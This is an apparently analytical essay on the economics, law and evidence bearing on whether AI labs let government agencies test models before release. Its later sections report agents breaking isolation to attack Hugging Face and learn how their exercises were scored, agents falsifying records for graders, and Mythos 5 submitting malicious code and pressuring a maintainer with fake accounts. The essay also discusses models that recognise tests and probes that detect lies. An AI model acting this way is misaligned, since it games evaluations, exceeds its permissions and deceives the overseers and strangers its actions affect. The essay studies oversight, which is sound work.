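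Developers would probably need staff with security clearances and procedures for protecting secrets during the review. If 20 engineers worked only on the review for a month, and each cost the company $1 million a year, the total would be about $1.7 million. A lab that loses $20 million for every day of delay would lose that much in two hours. The lab may still be reluctant to assign the engineers if it needs them to finish the model.

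The risk to trade secrets is harder to estimate. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, advises developers to examine the terms closely before they opt in, because the order leaves the details of its protections to be negotiated. The firm adds that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies a competitive advantage. A foreign developer might also get into trouble in its own country for giving its model to an American intelligence agency.

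A rival can learn from a lab's warnings even if nothing leaks. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own system and can warn defenders. The warning helps them prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress, so the rival may invest sooner. Labs further ahead lose more from this and withhold warnings more often. In the model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the rival's response, which is a point in favour of private reports to an agency. Ding also finds that when a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though they speed up the rival. Nobody has yet checked these mathematical results against how labs behave.

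Officials may also use the findings against the lab by pressing it to withdraw the model or limit who can use it. Labs face this risk even if they don't cooperate, so only the risk that testing adds counts as a loss from cooperating. The government can act against a model it has never tested, and Anthropic's practice of submitting models early did not stop officials from suspending public access to Fable. But a bad test result gives officials a specific reason to act, perhaps before the lab has earned anything from the model.

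### When a flaw is on record

A test that finds a flaw also leaves a record that the lab knew about it. If the lab releases the model anyway and the flaw hurts someone, the victim's lawyers will look for that record. Ropes & Gray sees this risk in the executive order's clearinghouse for information about software flaws, because a court could order a company to hand over what it shared. A report on a model could be just as useful to a victim's lawyers.

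The Ford Pinto shows how much such evidence can matter. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was severely burned as a boy when another car rear-ended the Pinto he was riding in. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company, so they depend heavily on what it knew. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company could have made it safer at little cost. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

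Refusing to look for dangers is not a safe way for a lab to avoid liability. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and keep up with expert knowledge of the dangers. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard of care, which is the care a court expects of a reasonable company. A lab that refused a test its rivals took might then have to justify that refusal to a jury.

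An audit record mainly hurts a lab that ignores it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies in court, because an audit can document that a company took reasonable care before anything went wrong. But suppose testers report 40 weaknesses, and the lab repairs 35 and judges the other five too minor to delay the release. If one of those five later causes harm, the decision to leave it unrepaired will look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The lab can best protect itself by recording its reasons when it makes the decision.

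Government testing carries more of this risk than a private test that the lab's lawyers commission. Companies often run sensitive investigations through lawyers so that the results stay privileged and opponents in court usually cannot demand them. A company that gives those results to an agency generally loses the privilege. The agency may be able to refuse a public request for the report, as the nuclear regulator did with INPO's, but a court can still order the company to produce its own copy.

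A safe harbour, which shields a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions, could make labs less afraid of what testers might find. Ropes & Gray note that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may already protect companies that share information about cyber threats within the law's limits. Some regulators also reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. Executive Order 14409 offers a cooperating lab no comparable protection if its model later causes harm.

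Ball would consider a safe harbour for certified labs, but Brundage and colleagues are warier, arguing that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. In their view, the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the lab could not plausibly have prevented, even with the best available practices. Protection limited to such cases would do little for a lab that released a model after testers had warned it about a fixable flaw.

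### What the lab gets in return

The most direct benefit is the chance to fix a flaw before launch instead of after an attack. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United States and Britain have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Fixing a flaw later usually costs more, because attackers may already have used it and customers may have built products that depend on the model.

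Testing can also reassure customers. If 500 banks each spend $200,000 investigating the same model, they spend $100 million in total, and most will learn less than a skilled auditor with inside access would. A shared audit could replace much of that work and help a careful lab stand out from one that merely claims to be careful. A classified government review serves these purposes poorly because the lab may not be able to show banks the results. The benefit also depends on the lab's business. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize selling to businesses, so they face little pressure from customers.

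Insurers want standard information about risk before they set a price, and audits could provide it. Brundage and colleagues cite a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company, under which businesses that build on audited models could get better terms. Two of the paper's authors work for that company. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with the ordinary risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Lower premiums would therefore give labs little reason to invite tests for the worst dangers.

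Government contracts may be a stronger reason to cooperate. The executive order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that labs that do so may find it harder to win federal contracts, become trusted partners or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Brundage and colleagues would explicitly require audits before the government buys AI for health or defence. Labs would at least know what they had to do if the requirement were published, but with an unwritten preference they have to guess which refusal will lose them a contract.

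A cooperating lab may also influence later rules. Brundage and colleagues argue that early habits around access and disclosure shape what regulators can realistically demand. A lab that lets testers in can show them which requests are practical and which would expose its secrets for little benefit. This influence could be worth more than any single contract, though the lab has no good way to estimate its value in advance.

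### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to let the government test a new model. It comes out ahead if

*p × d × L + b > D × r + q × K*

A lab gains more than it loses by cooperating if *pdL* + *b* > *rD* + *qK*. The left side is the expected gain. The chance that the model has a serious flaw that the lab missed is *p*, the chance that testers catch it in time is *d*, and the flaw would otherwise cost the lab *L*. Other benefits, such as contracts and reassured customers, are worth *b*. The right side is the expected loss. Testing delays the release by *D* days at a cost of *r* per day, and it adds a probability *q* that the government forces the lab to withdraw the model, at a cost of *K*.

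All figures here are illustrative. If there is a 4% chance of a flaw that would cost the lab $5 billion, and testing has a 50% chance of detecting it, the lab expects testing to save it $100 million. Another $50 million of benefits brings the expected gains to $150 million. Each day of delay costs the lab $20 million. The lab also faces a 2% chance of an 18-day withdrawal, the length of an actual one in 2026. That withdrawal would cost $360 million, which adds about $7 million to the lab's expected costs.

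| Delay from testing | Expected gains | Expected costs | Net result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because testing runs alongside the lab's own | $150 million | $7 million | $143 million gain |
| 7 days | $150 million | $147 million | $3 million gain |
| 30 days | $150 million | $607 million | $457 million loss |

The lab breaks even at a delay of just over seven days. If the testers had only a 5% chance of catching the flaw, it would break even at less than three days. Smaller risks hardly change the result. For example, a 0.5% chance of a leak that costs $2 billion adds $10 million in expected cost, the same as half a day's delay.

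The lab also has to estimate *p*, and an overconfident lab will estimate it too low. If it puts the chance of a missed flaw at 1% instead of 4%, it expects gains of only $75 million and refuses even the seven-day test. A lab that has already found a dangerous ability in its model gains little when testers find it too.

Suppose the flaw would cost society $50 billion, including the lab's share. With the same chances of a flaw and of catching it, testing averts $1 billion of expected harm. A 30-day review costing $607 million is therefore worthwhile for society, although the lab would refuse it. The review is worthwhile for society if the chance of a flaw is above about 2.4%, but the lab would agree to it only if it thought the chance was above about 22%. The delay could cost society less than it costs the lab, because rivals would pick up some of the lost sales, or more, because users would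 lose a month's use of the model.

Liability would close this gap only if the lab could pay for all the harm. Shortening the delay is more practical, because the lab and the public both gain when the government runs its tests at the same time as the lab.

### What directors may approve

A company's directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but they may generally approve a review that will probably cost the company money in the short term. Under the business judgment rule, American courts defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no personal conflict of interest. A board could reasonably conclude that a 30-day review protects the company's reputation or makes a harsher law less likely. Shareholders who disagreed would struggle to win in court, though they could try to vote the directors out.

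The same rule protects a board that considers testing and declines it. Directors face more legal risk if they ignore safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The lawsuit alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. The court required directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. A lab's board could do that without volunteering for government testing.

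An ordinary company's board takes a greater legal risk if it openly sacrifices shareholders' interests to protect strangers. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware court held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy they admitted was not meant to increase the company's value for shareholders. A board can usually avoid this problem by identifying a genuine business reason for cooperating with the audit.

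Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have more freedom as public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They could therefore give weight to the $50 billion of social harm in the example, but the public cannot sue them for giving it too little.

### Why two labs may wait for each other

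Much of the cost of delay depends on what rivals do. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a lab $100 million because its revenue arrives later, and another $500 million because customers sign with its only close rival or give up waiting. If both labs delay, neither loses customers to the other, and each loses only the $100 million. If one releases at once while the other waits, the early lab gains $300 million. As before, testing is worth $143 million to each lab, not counting the cost of delay.

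| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | A gains $43 million; B gains $43 million | A loses $457 million; B gains $300 million |
| Lab A releases at once | A gains $300 million; B loses $457 million | Neither gains or loses |

Both labs would rather test together than both release at once. But if B tests, A earns more by releasing, and if B releases, A avoids a large loss by releasing too. B faces the same choice, so neither lab tests.

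Now suppose a lab that skips the test loses government contracts or customers. A loss of $200 million does not change the outcome. If the loss is between $257 million and $457 million, A prefers to test if it expects B to test, but to release without testing if it expects B to do the same. Each lab may then wait for the other to commit. Above $457 million, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

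When each lab is waiting for the other to cooperate, a credible joint commitment can be enough. Officials could ask both to sign on the same day, as six companies did with the White House Accord, and announce if either drops out. Labs that privately agreed to delay their releases might break antitrust law, so they would need legal advice or a government-run arrangement. Shorter delays solve the problem without a penalty. If testing runs alongside the labs' own work, each lab gains $143 million whether or not its rival takes part.

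### When silence is bad news

Customers can reward a lab for good results only if they can tell it apart from other labs. The theory that sellers of good products will disclose their quality without a law requiring it depends on how buyers interpret silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the theory with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes about a box but cannot lie. If he says it contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

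When some AI labs publish their test results, others might have reason to do the same. Suppose four labs would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on an outside test of safeguards, and customers know the four scores but not which lab earned which. If no lab publishes, customers treat each one as average, at 60. The labs with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the remaining two average 40, so the lab with 50 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last lab scored 30, even if it says nothing.

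Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. By this reasoning, someone who reads a lab's ten best results out of a hundred should assume the other ninety are no better than the worst of the ten.

The process stops if labs with good scores cannot publish them. American officials have halted publication of their test results, and if the labs in the example could not prove their scores any other way, customers would assume that all four had scored the average of 60, including the best lab, which scored 90, and the worst. Labs can publish outside findings themselves, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 companies had promised to let outsiders report their findings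 independently and without suppression.

A lab can keep some control over publication while still letting customers draw conclusions from its silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Customers would then know that the lab had chosen to withhold results, though they might misjudge a lab that did so only to protect a trade secret.

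The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Milgrom notes that buyers in his model can detect when a seller is concealing information, and he leaves the case where they cannot for later work. Suppose customers think scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 are equally likely, but half of all labs have never run the test. If labs with 50 or 30 keep quiet, the average quality of silent labs is about 53, so a lab with 50 does better by saying nothing. A lab that expects a bad score might also decide not to run the test, because customers cannot tell whether a silent lab is hiding its score or does not know it.

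In Ding's model, the labs furthest ahead are the most likely to withhold warnings. A lab's silence could therefore mean that it has something dangerous, something valuable, or both.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence for the theory to work. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player learned a number and could reveal or hide it, while another tried to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. Players tended to hide low numbers, and many guessers guessed too high when a number was hidden.

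In an article for VoxEU, the three economists report that guesses improved when the guessers learned how often players with each number had stayed silent, and that players then revealed more. A bank choosing an AI supplier may be more careful than a participant in an experiment, but businesses do not seem to think customers always read silence correctly. In 1998, the National Restaurant Association fought a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, which would have made little sense if customers already assumed the worst about restaurants that disclosed nothing.

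### How the threat of a law changes the decision

A lab may accept a costly review if it thinks refusing will bring a costlier law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) analyses this kind of bargain between a regulator and a polluter. The polluter accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs less than the law would, after allowing for the chance that the law never passes. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), explains that both sides may save money, because a voluntary agreement can be cheaper to administer and gives the firm more freedom in how to meet the target.

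The lab in the example loses $457 million on a 30-day review. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Congress will pass a law costing the lab $2 billion, and that volunteering cuts the chance to 10%. Volunteering then lowers the expected cost of the law by $600 million, which is more than the lab loses on the review, so it volunteers. If volunteering reduced the chance by less than about 23 percentage points, the lab would refuse.

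There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when this threat grew. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. But membership is an indirect measure, and AI safety has no record of each company's conduct as simple as a record of its chemical releases.

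A threat against a whole industry also tempts companies to leave compliance to others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each earn $100 while emitting 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and will impose a tax that leaves each firm with $64 if they miss that target. If both firms cut their emissions to 8 units, each earns $96. If one firm cuts to 6 units alone, it earns $84 and the other keeps its $100.

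Each firm would prefer the other to make the cut, but a firm that cuts alone still earns $84, compared with $64 under the tax, so one of them volunteers. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acted alone would earn only $36, no more than it would under the tax, so both may refuse. Even when the voluntary approach works, it can be wasteful, because one firm makes cuts that would cost less if the two shared them.

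A lab cannot make up for a rival's untested model by having its own tested twice, whereas a factory can offset its neighbour's pollution by cutting more of its own. If most labs join a voluntary programme, Congress may therefore delay legislation while the most dangerous model goes unexamined.

Volunteering can also weaken the rules that follow, because a lab has reason to offer the least demanding programme that will satisfy legislators. If a seven-day review lowers the chance of a law as much as a 30-day one, the lab will offer seven days. Maxwell and colleagues describe this process in cases where people who want regulation must spend time and money to get it. Companies restrain themselves just enough that those people no longer think a political fight is worthwhile. The public gets some protection without the fight, but perhaps less than a law would have provided.

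In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was greatest when every company in the industry joined. If the same holds for AI, a programme that every leading developer joins is the most likely to take the place of a law. But a vote in Congress is harder to sway than a decision in an experiment, because lobbying and party politics also matter.

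A weak voluntary programme may also be a sign that no law was coming. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) argues that governments may turn to such programmes because political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. The review window in Executive Order 14409 shrank from 90 days to 30 after reported objections from industry, which fits this explanation. If no law is likely, a lab has little reason to offer more than the order asks, because refusing is unlikely to lead to anything worse.

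Legislators could strengthen the threat by carrying it out unless every company cooperates. If the regulator in Dawson and Segerson's example imposed the tax unless both firms took part, dropping out would cut a firm's profit from $96 to $64, so neither would want to leave. Congress could similarly pass an audit law that takes effect only if a large developer releases a frontier model without government testing. But a lab that wanted the law, perhaps because it would hurt rivals more, could bring it into force by refusing a single test.

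## Whether government testers find what labs miss

The value of a government test depends on how likely it is to catch a flaw the lab's own staff missed, and nobody has measured that. Government testers have found serious flaws in products that OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing themselves, but the fullest accounts of those flaws come from the companies, and most of the American testers' work is secret.

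### Flaws reported in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they attacked the product after its release. They found two new security flaws that a skilled attacker could sometimes have used to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

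CAISI first thought that the flaws in OpenAI's product were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Further work produced an attack that got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The product was already on sale, so the finding did not affect its launch.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer and in more depth. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met the company's staff about once a week. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could examine one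 layer at a time.

The institute's findings led to more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a method that defeated all the safeguards took sophisticated work and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who tried.

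Both governments' testers also found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, working with early safeguards and unprotected models. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. One general method of attack exposed a whole class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

Neither company describes a release that these findings delayed or cancelled. The testing improved safeguards while launches went ahead, which is the outcome a lab would most like. These cases don't show what a lab would do if testers found a danger it couldn't fix quickly.

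The companies and the agencies all had reasons to present the work as a success. NIST and the AI Security Institute both referred readers to the companies' own posts when they announced the results. The basic facts are still probably right, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw that would have let strangers impersonate its customers.

It is harder to know what would have happened without government testing. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, which suggests UK AISI caught things other testers missed. But OpenAI does not report how many of the institute's findings its own staff already knew about, or how many a private firm with the same access would have made.

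That overlap would also help in estimating how many flaws remain. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a lab finds *a* flaws, government testers working separately find *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

*N = a × b ÷ c*

Suppose the lab finds 30 flaws, the government finds 12, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 90 (30 × 12 ÷ 4). The two teams have found 38 different flaws, so about 52 remain. If ten of the government's 12 were already on the lab's list, the estimate would be 36, of which the teams would have found 32. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. But officials would learn more from even a rough estimate than from a count of reports, and a lab could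 publish the estimate without revealing any flaw.

### What the two institutes have published

UK AISI has published more than its American counterpart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. In early 2024, models completed about a tenth of the hacking tasks the institute considered apprentice-level, and by late 2025 they completed about half. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

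These results help a government follow the whole field, but they are a poor guide to whether any one lab missed something. The institute's 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos was more specific, but it confirmed a danger Anthropic had already announced.

The institute's tests in July 2026 revealed more, partly because they went wrong. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, running with live internet access, took 19 actions that the testers had not sanctioned. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (UK AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm, and the institute has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models under test.

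The incident revealed dangerous behaviour that a more restricted test might have missed, but the testers' carelessness also exposed strangers to that behaviour. Such carelessness is a risk of testing, so a lab deciding whether to share a model with weaker safeguards should ask how securely the agency will run it.

CAISI has published few of its more than 40 evaluations. Those it has published include joint reports with the British institute in 2024 and evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when testers used a common method of getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission to test the model or publish the result.

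CAISI therefore publishes more detailed findings about foreign competitors than about the companies that cooperate with it. It may have good security reasons for this, but outsiders cannot tell how many dangers, if any, the 40 evaluations uncovered, or whether any changed a release. They also cannot check the newer federal programme's methods. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement settling a dispute with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project over a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

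### What governments know and what they lack

Governments have the clearest advantage over labs on nuclear weapons. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration used some of the government's secret knowledge to build a classifier that the company could use. Anthropic has run it on real conversations and reports good early results. The company plans to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the agency's knowledge could help protect models the agency has never tested.

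Little of the government testing that companies described in 2025 clearly depended on classified knowledge. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary computer security with knowledge of how to mislead AI agents, and a good private firm might have found it. But the public record probably understates what governments add, because officials are least likely to publish findings that drew on classified knowledge.

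A lab usually knows its model better than government testers do. Its engineers have watched the model through months of training, can search records of its internal use, and know which earlier versions misbehaved. CAISI at first misjudged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which shows how hard it can be to assess an unfamiliar system, though its staff corrected the mistake themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that ongoing work with testers achieves more than a single evaluation. That is a reason not to rely on one review of up to 30 days, especially if each model gets new testers.

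Labs also have far more computing power than government testers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used up its $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days. CAISI's annual budget would pay for only 25 such investigations, with nothing left for staff or other expenses. An agency this small will often need free computing from the companies it examines, which gives those companies some control over how much it can find.

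### How access, data and computing power trade off

Labs that resist giving testers deep access could offer more data or computing power instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when that exchange works. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deeply the probe could access the audited model, how many of the model's answers it was given, and how large the probe was.

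At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it also received the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, it had to detect when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. In the third, the probe predicted whether a language model's reply was a lie.

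For the second and third tasks, the researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was large enough | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
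| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 0.5 to about 0.7 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | First visible hidden layer added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 |

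Access to the model's internals mattered little for measuring fairness because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor who can collect enough outputs can measure it, so a company that allows plenty of queries could reasonably refuse to reveal the internals for this purpose.

Detecting manipulation depended heavily on access to the model's internal calculations. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many answers it was given. A dishonest developer can easily substitute one plausible answer for another but would find it harder to fake every stage of the calculation. The layer nearest the input was especially useful, perhaps because it preserved details of the query that later layers had lost. Labs that want outsiders to trust their evidence therefore have a reason to share more than outputs.

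Lie detection fell between the two. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Data could replace access for Mistral, but not on average across the four models, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

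The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. The probes with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model facing a harmful request gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance. More data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An auditor with excellent results on a standard set of lies could still miss an important lie of a different kind.

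These experiments differ greatly from a government test of a frontier model. Most of the audited models were tiny, the language models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which an auditor usually does not. The researchers used "computing power" to mean the size of the probe, so the results don't show that a government could test an AI agent thoroughly on a small budget. They also didn't test whether it helps to retrain a model or read a company's internal records. However, Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary access failed.

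The study gives labs a reason to begin negotiations with government testers by establishing what question the testers want to answer. Many queries may be enough to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but more queries are a poor substitute for looking inside the model or the company when testers want to know whether either is misleading them.

### What private investigators have found

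METR has recently examined labs more broadly than government testers have. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Testing a single model before launch does not address those risks.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, which made it a light review by METR's standards. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They did not think the evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods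 would detect the risk if it were higher.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for outside review with confidential access, though the review required neither classified knowledge nor government staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

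Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept its right to redact confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. An accompanying METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already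 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Greater access let METR question a specific judgement by Anthropic, but left the public less able to check METR's reasoning. A government auditor would face the same difficulty with commercial and classified secrets. METR's agreement did allow it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Government testers could adopt the same rule without revealing anything sensitive.

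Outside scrutiny can also help before the outsiders read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The staff might not have looked at the missed set if an outsider had not been waiting for the records.

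### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much investigators can learn in a short time and how far a company can shape what they learn. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the investigators' own report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

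They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and chose the dates the investigation would cover.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were accidentally impossible, and the agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

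Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records because they expected a grader to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious attempts at falsification, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on a model's records may therefore have to consider tampering by the model as well as dishonesty by the company.

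More data improved the investigation considerably. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more complete search, which led the researchers to revise their report substantially. Their account would have been less reliable if the audit had ended on schedule after two days.

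The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and sometimes accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically. The investigators checked what they could and noticed no lies, but acknowledged that they might have missed some.

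OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR reported that it knew of no important redactions other than those it noted in the text. The investigators also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Government testers probably face the same pressure as long as they need an invitation.

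The investigation did not cover the agents' behaviour in training since May, their later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR had earlier called for investigators to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge the proposed remedy. Such work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Goyal and colleagues describe the six-day inquiry as the only external investigation of the breach. They add that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. A public body with legal powers could have chosen its own questions and dates, but it would still have needed people who could interpret the transcripts.

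### When a model recognises the test

Testers usually want to know how a model will behave in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

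The break-in attempt during the British tests in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's apparent beliefs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the episode in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

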